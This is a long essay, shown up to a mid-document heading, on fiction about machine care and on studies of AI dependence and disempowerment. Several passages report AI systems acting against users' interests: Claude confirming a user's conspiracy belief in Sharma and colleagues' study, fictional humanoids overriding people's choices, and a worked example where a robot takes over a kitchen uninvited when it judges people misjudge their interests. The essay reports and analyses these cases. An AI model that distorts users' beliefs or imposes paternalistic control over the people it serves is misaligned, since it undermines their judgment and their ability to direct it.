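When Yudkowsky raised the subject of advanced AI, people often cited *The Terminator* as if it had happened on another planet. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) argues that this is a mistake because a story shows only that an author chose to depict something, for reasons that may or may not include his best forecast. Authors also can't write "I don't know". To show this, Yudkowsky invents a hero who creeps through an alien spacecraft with a titanium sword (30 per cent probability), an iron crowbar (20 per cent) or a shimmering black discus (45 per cent). A readable story has to settle on one weapon, so it is always more definite than its author's knowledge justifies.

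This is a reason not to take an author's word for something, but we should still consider the arguments in the story. If a notorious liar hands you a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, you shouldn't trust his assurance that he has checked it, but you can check it yourself, and his character doesn't affect whether the proof is sound.

The stories of machine care make some claims that readers must take on trust and others that they can check by reasoning. Readers have only Forster's word that people who lived as Vashti does would come to dread direct experience. But they can work out for themselves that a machine that counts every risk and no benefits will forbid carpentry, however small the danger. That would be true even if Williamson had written the story only to please Campbell. Forster's point that a repair system can't be relied on to repair itself is just as easy to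 check.

Selection can also distort the overall balance of arguments, though it doesn't make any single argument less sound. A jury that heard only the prosecution could verify every point and still convict an innocent woman. If editors prefer gloomy stories, readers will have seen the best arguments against machine care but perhaps not the best ones for it.

Some philosophers doubt that fiction can do even this much. In *Book Symposium*, a summary of his book *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), Gregory Currie says that the comparison between fictions and good thought experiments "breaks down under pressure". Lamarque's review of the book says that Currie attributes this to the complexity of literary narratives and the importance of style. A philosopher who wants to know whether dependence is bad will describe two lives that differ only in dependence. Forster gives Vashti no teeth, no window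 and a face like a fungus. These details, and the skill with which he describes them, make it harder to know whether readers are reacting to her dependence.

Currie's doubts about imagined experience are more damaging to these stories. He says fiction offers "an easily won certainty about mental events". Viewers of *WALL-E* can be sure that the captain is restless because Stanton made him so, but a real captain might deny it or not know. Currie also argues that nobody has shown how the experiences readers imagine relate to those people have in such situations. This is a problem for a story about prison too, but its readers can at least ask a former prisoner, whereas nobody has yet lived under total machine care. Currie even considers the idea that readers only pretend to learn from fiction, as part of the same game in which they pretend that the characters are real.

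Kjeldgaard-Christiansen (2020), in another review of *Imagining and Knowing*, quotes Currie's complaint that whole books praise fiction's power to improve readers without considering whether there is evidence for it. Boyd, in *Learning from Fiction?*, replies that Currie underrates the imagination and misunderstands science, which aims at bold discoveries that often overturn what people thought was secure. This is a good defence of guessing, but scientists go on to test their guesses, and Williamson couldn't test his because he had no humanoids.

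The 2010 post *fictional evidence vs fictional insight*, a reply to Yudkowsky, suggests that a story can bring to mind a possibility the reader had never considered and ought to take seriously, even if it provides little evidence that the possibility is real. "With Folded Hands" presumably led many readers to think for the first time that a robot built to keep them safe might be dreadful. But one reader commented that Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* had seemed an amazingly useful new perspective and had then left him too paranoid. Yudkowsky has a similar worry, that a vivid possibility keeps people from considering others. Someone who has just read about the humanoids is likely to ask whether to accept everything they offer or nothing, and may not think of accepting help only with certain chores, such as laundry.

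### Two pleasant futures that found readers

Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888) shows that a story can succeed without comfort going wrong. Julian West, a rich young Bostonian, falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in the year 2000. His host, Dr Leete, explains at great length how the nation now organises all work and gives everyone an equal share of what it produces. People choose goods from samples and have them delivered from a central warehouse, and they listen to live concerts by telephone. In the most frightening chapter, West dreams that he is back in 1887. The book sold hundreds of thousands of copies, and its admirers founded clubs across the United States to promote its ideas.

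William Morris thought Bellamy's future was regimented and relied much too heavily on machinery, and he published his own in *News from Nowhere* (1890). His narrator wakes in an England without money or masters and travels up the Thames to a hay harvest. Most of the violence is in an old man's account of the revolution long before, but there is also a recent killing over a love affair. Orwell called the book "a sort of goody-goody version" of Wells's utopias and complained of its "watery melancholy", but it has always had readers.

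So writers can hold an audience without making comfort fail, and the plot explanation describes a tendency at most. Both books had advantages that Forster's story lacked. They were political programmes, and many people read them for the politics. Their first readers also lived among slums and strikes, so they could contrast the comfort in the books with the hardship around them. A man working twelve-hour shifts could enjoy reading about Dr Leete's Boston roughly as the Cratchits enjoyed their goose, because he had so little comfort himself.

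Neither book shows total machine care. Bellamy's citizens serve in an "industrial army" from age 21 to 45 and look forward to retirement as the best part of life. His book therefore depicts several happy decades without necessary work, but not a whole life without it. Morris gives machines only the jobs that would be irksome by hand, and people do the rest because they enjoy it. Some have begun to worry that there won't be enough work for everyone.

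Morris probably kept work in his ideal England because he believed in it, and not just because it gave his story a harvest to describe. He had been telling lecture audiences for years that people need useful work they can take pleasure in.

Morris also anticipated the sceptic's point. On the way up the Thames, his narrator meets an old grumbler who has read nineteenth-century novels and finds them "much more alive" than new ones. He credits unlimited competition for this. His granddaughter Ellen tells him that the world they live in should interest him more than books do. She seems right to separate the two, since a country could produce worse novels and still be a better place to live.

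### The same fear without a plot

The fear of machine care also appears in essays, which don't need plots, and this suggests that it doesn't come only from storytelling. Tocqueville expressed it before any of the stories existed. In *The Road to Wigan Pier* (1937), a work of reporting and argument, Orwell complained that machines tend to make life safe and soft, and that people who admire courage and effort are working to abolish the need for them. He laughed at the idea of Utopians "saving their souls with fretwork". Hobbies couldn't fill the gap, he thought, because nobody would go on doing by hand what a machine could do at once. Suits later imagined people doing by hand what machines could do for them, and he called it a game.

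Orwell was partly arguing with Wells's novels, so his essay isn't independent of fiction. But the non-fiction came first in the case of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), which takes its epigraph from the philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev. Berdyaev had warned that utopias were becoming possible and that people would have to find ways of avoiding them. By 1943 Orwell thought that the wish to avoid such a world had become "a conscious political motive" and was one source of Fascism. If so, the fear had spread well beyond novelists, but Orwell gives no evidence of how many people shared it.

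Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* recommends imagining an ordinary day in utopia after the novelty has worn off. A tired peasant would be delighted to hear that he never has to work again, but two months later he might be enjoying it less. This is a sensible check on first impressions, but it is meant for novelists as well as futurists, and the peasant's boredom is imaginary, like Vashti's in *The Machine Stops*.

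A reader who commented on *Serious Stories* gave an example from real life: many comfortable Westerners choose to pay a great deal of money for painful experiences, such as climbing Everest. This suggests that some people value difficulty for its own sake, but very few of those who could afford to climb Everest have tried. Those who do go return to centrally heated homes, so they may want only occasional hardship in an otherwise comfortable life.

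Essayists also have reasons to be gloomy, because a warning attracts more attention than a reassurance, but they have been less unanimous than storytellers. Oscar Wilde, in "The Soul of Man under Socialism" (1891), wanted machines to do all the dull and dirty work so that people could make beautiful things or contemplate the world. Keynes was hopeful as well as worried, and Danaher welcomes the end of work. If a count showed that essays are more evenly divided than stories, the difference would be a rough measure of how much the needs of plot distort fiction.

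### Where the explanations disagree

Cave and Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorts what it finds into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for longer lives but fear losing their identity. They hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear that human beings will become redundant to one another, which is close to Vashti's situation. They hope for power over others but fear that the machines will rise against them. They also hope for ease, a life free of work, but fear obsolescence. This classification doesn't show how many of the works that promise ease end badly.

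The pairing of ease with obsolescence is still hard for the sceptic to explain. A writer who only needed trouble could use a breakdown or a revolt, which would be much easier to dramatise than uselessness. Williamson's story stops as soon as Underhill folds his hands. If writers keep including obsolescence even though it makes poor scenes, it may be because it worries them.

Readers could be worried about money, though. In these writers' world, a worker nobody needed soon couldn't pay the rent, and readers may carry that fear into stories where rent no longer exists. The explanation from real value predicts that people would still mind being useless if they were certain of an income for life. Neither the explanation from plot nor the fear of unemployment predicts this.

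Other kinds of contentment support the sceptic. If plots need trouble, any lasting happiness should be hard to write about, including kinds that hardly anyone thinks are bad. Orwell's observation about Heaven fits this prediction well. Novelists also often stop at the wedding, and few readers take that as evidence against marriage. Someone who thinks dull stories about machine care reveal a flaw in it has to explain why dull stories about Heaven and happy marriages don't reveal flaws in them.

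Yudkowsky used to assume that a wish-granting AI would end all stories, and that this was a problem only for authors. He later came to think that his failure to imagine any story he would want to read about such a world might have pointed to the reason he wouldn't want to live in it. That is possible, but a story about a year without toothache would also be dull, and that doesn't make such a year bad to live through.

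In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky offers another explanation of why utopias are dull. He argues that authors who want to advertise a future make it comforting and safe, whereas a future that was really better would unsettle us. On this view, an author could write an exciting story about good machine care by making the care strange. *utopia links*, on the website Cold Takes, quotes a less flattering explanation from the blog Overcoming Bias, which is that people praise peace and comfort because doing so sounds good, but crave "fights by which we might rise relative to others". If that is right, having someone to look after wouldn't cure the restlessness of the Axiom's captain, though a rival might.

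A contented, idle man can be the hero of a story in which he is perfectly cared for. P. G. Wodehouse's stories about Bertie Wooster are an example, although they contain no machines. Bertie has inherited money and no job. His valet, Jeeves, runs his flat, rescues him from every difficulty, and gets rid of any clothes Jeeves considers unsuitable. Bertie is nearly as well cared for as the passengers in *WALL-E* and is overruled more often, yet readers have found his life delightful for a century. The plots come from the troubles his aunts and friends keep bringing him.

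Readers' affection for Bertie also suggests that they don't find idleness horrible in itself. But Bertie isn't obsolete, because his friends come to him for help and he goes to a lot of trouble for them, even if Jeeves usually solves the problem. If a robot valet settled the friends' problems before they reached the flat, Bertie would have nothing to do for anyone and there would be no story.

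## Evidence from care homes, guaranteed income and AI assistance

Bertie Wooster thrives under Jeeves's care because P. G. Wodehouse wrote him that way. Researchers have studied real people in partly similar situations: care home residents, poor people who receive a guaranteed income, and professionals who use AI for part of their work. If people need to make their own choices and do necessary work, those who lose some of either should be worse off.

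### The plants on the fourth floor

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that many old people in institutions were frail partly because they had nothing to decide. If so, some of the damage might be reversible. They tested this on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home and published the results in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976).

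The home's administrator called a meeting on each floor. On the fourth floor she told the residents that they were responsible for themselves. They could choose a plant to look after and which night to see a film. On the second floor she stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents. These residents got plants and a film too, but the nurses watered the plants and the staff picked the night, which made their care a gentle version of the humanoids' service.

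Three weeks later the residents on the fourth floor were more alert and active, and nurses judged that 93 per cent of them had improved, against 21 per cent on the second floor. Rodin and Langer went back after eighteen months and found that the benefits had lasted. *Mindfulness* (2010), Harvard Magazine's profile of Langer, mentions that fewer of the fourth-floor residents had died. On the fourth floor 7 of 47 residents had died (15 per cent), compared with 13 of 44 on the second (30 per cent).

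The evidence from this experiment is weaker than its place in nearly every introductory psychology course suggests. If each resident's survival were independent of everyone else's, luck alone would produce a gap in deaths at least this large about 9 times in 100. Rodin and Langer at first calculated a much lower probability, and published a correction in 1978.

The residents' outcomes weren't independent, either. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* explains that the researchers chose two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned a treatment to each floor, rather than to each resident. A kind nurse or an outbreak of flu could have changed the results for a whole floor.

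Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ measures how alike people in the same group tend to be. With about 45 residents on a floor and a ρ of only 0.05, the factor is 1 + (44 × 0.05) = 3.2. The 91 residents then provide about as much information as 28 independent people, and luck would produce the gap in deaths about one time in three. Nobody can calculate the actual ρ, because each treatment was given to only one floor.

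The experiment bears mainly on lost capacity, since Langer and Rodin thought that a life without decisions had weakened the residents. It may also bear on obsolescence, because the plants on the fourth floor needed somebody to look after them, like the seedling that the captain waters in *WALL-E*. But the method of difference requires changing one feature at a time, and the fourth floor got an encouraging talk, some choices and a plant all at once, so we can't tell which of them helped.

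A few later researchers tried something similar. In *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, 14 residents heard a message about personal control and got real opportunities to exercise it, while another 14 heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. Groups that small can show whether residents notice the extra control, but they provide little evidence about whether it affects how long residents live.

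### Visits that stopped

Richard Schulz published a better-designed experiment in the same year as Langer and Rodin. He randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home, individually, to four groups of ten. For two months, students visited three of the groups but not the fourth. Residents in the first group decided when their student came and how long the visit lasted. Those in the second had no say but knew the schedule in advance, and the third group's visitors came unannounced.

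The residents who controlled the visits ended up healthier and in better spirits than those whose visitors came unannounced or who had no visitors at all. But the residents who only knew the schedule did about as well as those who set it. This weakens the case for using nursing-home research as proof that people need to run their own lives, because a caring machine could easily keep to a timetable. However, groups of ten are too small to rule out a modest advantage from choosing.

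In a follow-up published in 1978, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents two, two and a half, and three and a half years after the experiment. The two groups that had gained from the visits had declined sharply once the visits ended, while the other two had stayed much the same. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that Langer and Rodin's residents kept their gains because they had learned to credit themselves, whereas Schulz's residents owed theirs to students who had since left.

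His experiment bears on isolation, and the follow-up bears on what happens when a system people depend on fails. The follow-up also complicates the idea of reversible care. The students did nothing wrong by going home, but if losing a good thing leaves people worse off than never having had it, being free to stop the care doesn't put them back where they started. The study had so few residents that this is only a hint.

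### A thousand dollars a month

Nursing-home residents are old and often ill, so their decline might be weak evidence about healthy people who no longer have to work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, a 2024 working paper by Eva Vivalt and colleagues, reports on one of the largest American trials of a guaranteed income. The researchers gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave 2,000 similar people $50 a month for comparison.

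The people who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's. They received $11,400 a year more in payments than that group, so they gave up roughly 13 cents of other income for every extra dollar.

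People who received the guaranteed income spent more of the time they gained on leisure than on anything else. They didn't find better jobs, and there was no clear rise in education, except perhaps among the youngest. They spent most of the extra money on ordinary things like food, rent and transport, and gave more to other people. Other research on the same trial found that stress fell in the first year, but the improvement soon faded.

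People with less need to earn kept nearly all their working hours and mostly used the time they gained to relax. That gives a little support to someone who fears a future like the Axiom, but nothing in these results suggests that the extra leisure harmed them. A thousand dollars a month isn't enough for most families to live on, and everyone knew that the payments would stop after three years.

The trial is weak evidence about obsolescence. Employers still wanted these people's work, and their children still needed bringing up. The money even gave them new ways to be useful, such as helping a relative with the rent, which nobody would need under total machine care. The trial does bear on lost capacity, because three years of payments didn't make many people lose the habit of working.

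### Looking for polyps without the machine

AI assistance is closer to the machines in the stories, because it replaces skilled effort rather than income. Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Since about 2020, AI programs have been able to mark suspicious tissue on the doctor's screen during the examination.

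*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors perform without AI after using it regularly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4 per cent) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the three months after. At that rate, doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per thousand.

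The fall is probably too large to be due to chance, but it might have causes other than AI, such as a change in the patients or the season. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that continuous exposure "might reduce" detection.

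A newer trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, rather than those that found an adenoma, which takes a laboratory test to identify.

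The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 per cent while using it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it, but apparently neither improved nor harmed their performance without it. However, three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the result for this group is less certain than the overall figures suggest.

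The two studies' results are closer than their headlines suggest. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after the AI was introduced were 0.69 times the earlier odds, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.89. In Norway, the odds for the experienced doctors were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. If the two measures are comparable, a decline of 15 or 20 per cent in the odds would fit both results.

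The Polish doctors were also still using AI for some patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps the Poles had kept their skill but were paying less attention because they were used to a machine alerting them. That habit could wear off within weeks, so the Norwegian trial, whose last phase lasted months, might have missed it.

Training with AI may even help doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors and reported that those who had trained with AI did better. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on research by Okumura and colleagues, also presents that research as reassuring.

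All these studies bear on lost capacity and the danger of depending on a system that can fail. None gives much support to Forster's picture of faculties wasting away, at least over a few months in people who keep practising.

### Learning with the answers to hand

The Polish and Norwegian doctors already had a skill to lose, whereas passengers on the Axiom never learn to walk. A closer comparison for the passengers is someone who starts a new task with a machine already there to do it.

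Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python programming library that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions, and the other half had only web searches and the instructions. Afterwards everyone took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average. The paper reports this as a 17 per cent difference, though 4.15 is about 15 per cent of 27. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude and supported the research, gives average scores of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

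Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
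| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People in the last three rows did about as well as those without AI, or better. So an assistant needn't stop people learning if they use it to understand the task. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so the two who scored 86 per cent may have been the most curious to begin with.

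The programmers who worked without AI probably learned more because they got stuck more often. They typically ran into three errors, while the AI group ran into one, and the two groups' scores differed most on questions about finding mistakes. Kuno, in The Machine Stops, learned in much the same way by walking along his railway platform.

The experiment lasted about an hour and used crowd workers, who had little reason to care about Trio and were told to work as fast as they could. In an early pilot, Shen and Tamkin told some participants not to use AI, and 35 per cent of them used it anyway. Stricter warnings only reduced the share to about a quarter. This is discouraging for the hope that people on the improved Axiom will choose to do things the hard way, although a hobbyist who had picked the task for pleasure might behave differently.

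*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records looked as if AI was replacing their practice tended to improve more slowly, but this wasn't true of those on the rosters of two major international contests. Among people who reached one of those contests after AI became common, a bigger shift towards the same pattern was associated with better performance when AI was forbidden. The researchers think the contests select people who use AI to add to their practice, though a study like this can't show what caused what.

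Nobody yet knows how much learning AI is preventing across whole populations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why: experiments can measure what a few dozen people learn, while records of AI use cover enormous numbers of people but don't show whether they learned anything.

### What people let Claude decide

People can hand their judgment over to a machine even if they keep all their skills. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. By their definition, an assistant disempowers people if it leads them to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

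Severe cases were rare. The most common were conversations that could badly distort someone's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed that a conspiracy was persecuting them. These made up 0.076 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,100. The researchers found signs that a distorted belief had taken hold in 0.048 per cent, and that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. They think the real rates are higher, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

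Conversations about personal matters were much riskier than technical ones. About 8 per cent of those on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software. Some users had Claude write every message of a courtship, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. A few who sent such messages later regretted it, in words such as "it wasn't me". Others asked whether to shower or eat first, the kind of small matter in which Tocqueville thought freedom was most necessary.

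These conversations mainly concern altered minds. Some also concern isolation and lost capacity, because people came to prefer Claude to their friends or couldn't get through the day without it. The users weren't coerced, since they kept asking for more.

Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Approval was above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, but well below average when their actions or judgments had gone against their values, probably because these cases often included regret. Someone who has been misled doesn't know it, so her rating is no better evidence than Underhill's assurance that he is perfectly happy. Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings may instead be high because many people want somebody else to decide. If they would still want that with full information,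 a desire theorist has no obvious objection.

The measurements are rough. Another Claude model rated the conversations, and more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so a conversation that the model rated severe and a person rated moderate would still count as agreement. The researchers looked at each conversation separately and couldn't follow anyone over time. In a separate sample of rated conversations, disempowering patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether the models or the users had changed.

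### Losing a skill and living worse

A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI has lost some skill, at least for the moment, but the harm falls on his patients. He may be as happy as ever, and as long as the program works, his patients may be fine too. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used an AI assistant learned less than those who didn't but found the task easier, and both groups said they had enjoyed it. Some of the AI users later said they had been "lazy" and wished they had paid more attention, but this regret was mild, and the quiz may have prompted it.

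Sharma and colleagues separate the two losses in the same way. They don't count it as disempowering when someone who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars, but they would if the lost skill were one she needed to see her situation accurately or act on her values. People can also be harmed without losing any skill. The man who sent Claude's message to his girlfriend could presumably still have written his own.

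In most of these studies, a lost skill, like weak arms in Forster's story, matters because the machine might be absent or wrong. None of these researchers tried to measure whether using one's abilities well is good in itself, as Bradford believes it is.

None of them covered total, lifelong, competent care either. The nursing home came closest to total care, but its residents were old, and many had probably not wanted to move there. Everyone in these experiments had also grown up in a world where people had to do things for themselves. The studies could therefore overstate the harm of machine care, because people who had never known anything else might adapt to it better. They could also understate it, because adults who already have skills and ambitions can rely on them for a while, but children born into total care might never acquire any.

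The care was often poor as well. An assistant that tells a frightened man he is right about the conspiracy is doing its job badly, and a better one presumably wouldn't agree with him. The people who received $1,000 a month lived among others who had to work, so their experience doesn't show what would happen if nobody were needed. Uselessness might be easier to bear if everyone shared it, since there would be no busy neighbours to envy, but it might also be harder, since nobody would need anyone else's help.

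It would be unethical to raise a town under total care to test the effects, but researchers could at least repeat Langer and Rodin's experiment in a way that separated choosing from being needed. They would recruit several dozen care homes and randomly assign each one to give its residents more decisions to make, a plant each to look after, both, or neither. The plants would have to depend on the residents, so nurses would have to let neglected plants die. If the plants helped residents even where staff decided everything else, that would be evidence that being needed is good for people even when they aren't in charge.

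## How AI researchers use these stories

Experiments on nursing-home residents and programmers can't show what would happen to a whole society looked after by machines. Some AI researchers who worry about this have used Forster's story and Pixar's film to describe it. Russell (2019) uses both in the closing pages of *Human Compatible*, after setting out a design for machines that do what people want. He thinks even well-designed machines would leave this problem unsolved.

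Russell estimates that more than a hundred billion people have lived, and that they have spent about a trillion person-years learning what earlier generations knew and teaching it to later ones. Civilisation continued only because each generation did this. Once machines can store the knowledge and run things by themselves, people lose the practical reason to learn and teach it. Russell quotes Kuno's speech about the Machine, then compares humanity's future to the endless cruise in *WALL-E*.

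Russell calls this loss of skills a tragedy of the commons, in which choices that make sense for each person hurt everyone when combined. Someone who skips ten years of study loses little, because machines already have the skills, but if everyone skips it, nobody will know how to run anything. Forster blamed the collapse on people's desire for comfort. Russell also calls people lazy, but his argument would apply equally to energetic people who had better uses for the ten years.

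A society could avoid the worst of this fairly cheaply by paying a few thousand people to understand the power stations. But that would keep only those experts competent, and Russell wants everyone to stay competent.

Russell expects good machines to see that people value autonomy, and sometimes to refuse to help. The humanoids take Underhill's hammer away, whereas Russell's machine might hand it to him and tell him to mend the door himself. If Underhill asks for help and the machine refuses for his own good, this is still paternalism. Russell compares the machine to a parent who could tie a child's shoelaces but chooses not to, though he adds that children can't switch their parents off.

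His main remedy is a cultural movement that would teach people to admire ability and independence, much as Sparta admired military virtue. He admits this would mean engineering human preferences worldwide, perhaps with help from superintelligent machines. Readers of *With Folded Hands* may be uneasy about that, even if the goal is to make people more independent.

In the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell says that nobody in Forster's story has a useful job. That description fits the Axiom better, because Forster's Machine still needs people to run it.

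### Enfeeblement becomes a category of risk

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines enfeeblement as people becoming "physically or mentally weaker as a result of assistance or interference from AI systems". It also warns that weakened people might mismanage the dangerous technologies they inherit from earlier generations, a danger that Forster and Stanton leave out. As a remedy, it proposes tracking people's attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, social skills and physical health, so that somebody would notice a decline. Such a record would have helped Vashti's neighbours, who got used to each new fault in the Machine.

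Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, explain how a society might come to depend on machines for everything without anyone choosing it. A company that keeps its human staff while its rivals switch to cheaper, faster AIs will lose business, so it switches too. As AIs speed everything up, people can no longer follow what is happening, so they hand over more decisions. They then have little reason to learn anything. The paper compares the result to *WALL-E* and says that humanity would not be flourishing or in effective control, even if everyone who had lost a job were provided for.

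The comparison fits the passengers' condition but not its cause, since Buy n Large has no visible competitors. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which also mentions the film, offers a better fit by suggesting that developers reward AIs for being highly helpful and that people who get help with everything grow weak. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that people who let AI manage their money, careers and relationships may lose the ability to recognise bad advice. They would then be poor judges of whether they had become too dependent.

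Hendrycks and his co-authors also tell their own story, "Autonomous Economy". It begins with people letting AIs draft their emails. By the middle, people have lost the skills to govern themselves and would rather talk to AIs than to one another. In the end, the AIs pursue selfish aims with catastrophic results. This ending fits the authors' argument that competition favours selfish AIs, but it makes it harder to tell how bad they think enfeeblement would be by itself.

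### When institutions stop needing people

In *The Machine Stops*, Kuno says that the Machine would let people die if it could work without them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about real economies, governments and cultures.

People deliberately influence governments and companies by voting and boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that these institutions need people's work. A government that relies on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has reason to educate them and keep them fairly content. Companies need customers, who mostly get their money from wages. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. If AI takes over the work, all these forms of dependence on people weaken together. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI involved follows its instructions.

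An invented example shows two degrees of the problem. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and households buy 70 of them, roughly the American proportion. AI then raises output to 1,000 units, while the households' share falls to 7 per cent. They still get 70 units and live about as well as before, but they have little say over the other 930. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute disempowerment if AI firms' demand then makes land and energy ten times as expensive, because the households can afford only a tenth as much of them and some may go hungry in a very rich economy.

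Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a government taxed AI firms to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue. They point to rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but it was already democratic before it found oil, and Norwegians still do most of the country's work.

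Williamson imagined a small version of this. Underhill's bank drops him as soon as it has the humanoids' deposit, because it no longer needs his business. But a single brain plans the takeover of Two Rivers, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account ordinary competition is enough, and each institution makes it harder for the others to resist. For instance, companies that profit from AI can lobby the government and pay for advertising that makes people like the change.

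In *WALL-E*, the captain minds being unneeded because he wants to matter. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who are unneeded also lose bargaining power, which would endanger even those who enjoy doing nothing. Losing that power would also make machine care harder to reverse, since people with nothing to withhold can't easily insist on new terms.

The strength of Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on how much voting protects people whose work nobody needs. Retired people do little paid work, yet many governments treat them generously, because they vote and because workers expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues could correctly answer that pensioners live in states that still need workers, as every state so far has. But that also means nobody has seen a state without that need mistreat its citizens.

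*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenario's assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment could cause bankruptcies or unrest that halt the improvement. This would make a gradual loss of power less likely, but the outcome would not necessarily be better.

### A machine that doesn't know what you want

In "With Folded Hands," Sledge gives the humanoids a fixed order and no uncertainty about it. Stuart Russell instead proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want. In what he calls an assistance game, a person and a machine both act, and the machine's only aim is to get the person what she wants, which it learns from what she does.

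Suppose a robot is deciding whether to take over Aurora Underhill's cooking. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that she would be glad, a gain of 10 units for her, and a 40 per cent chance that she would hate it, a loss of 10. If it takes over without asking, the expected result is (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = +2. If it does nothing, the result is 0. If it offers and lets her refuse, she accepts only when she would be glad, so the expected result is 0.6 × 10 = +6. The robot does best by asking, because she knows whether she would be glad and it doesn't. For the same reason, it should let her switch it off.

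The robot has this reason only while it is uncertain. If it were sure that she would be glad, asking would gain nothing.

The robot also has to trust her answer. Suppose it estimates that she misjudges her own interests a fraction *q* of the time, refusing help she would have liked or accepting help she will hate. The offer is then worth 6 − 10*q*. Once *q* is above 0.4, this is less than 2, and the robot does better by taking over the kitchen. An assistance game therefore still allows paternalism if the machine estimates that people misjudge their own interests often enough.

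A machine that learns what people want from their behaviour can also get it wrong. If it watched Underhill at the end of *With Folded Hands*, it might conclude that he loves sitting still, when he is terrified. If it watched the Axiom's passengers in *WALL-E*, it would find little sign that they wanted to swim.

People's wants also change, and the machine can change them. Russell gives the real example of social media algorithms, which are designed to show users things they will click on. An algorithm can do this by learning a user's tastes, but Russell argues that it can get more clicks by making those tastes more predictable, for instance by moving the user towards more extreme politics. The humanoids similarly used surgery to change what people wanted. A machine that aims to give people what they want needs some rule about which changes to their wants are acceptable, and uncertainty about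 their present wants doesn't provide one.

### Counting the rooms a person can reach

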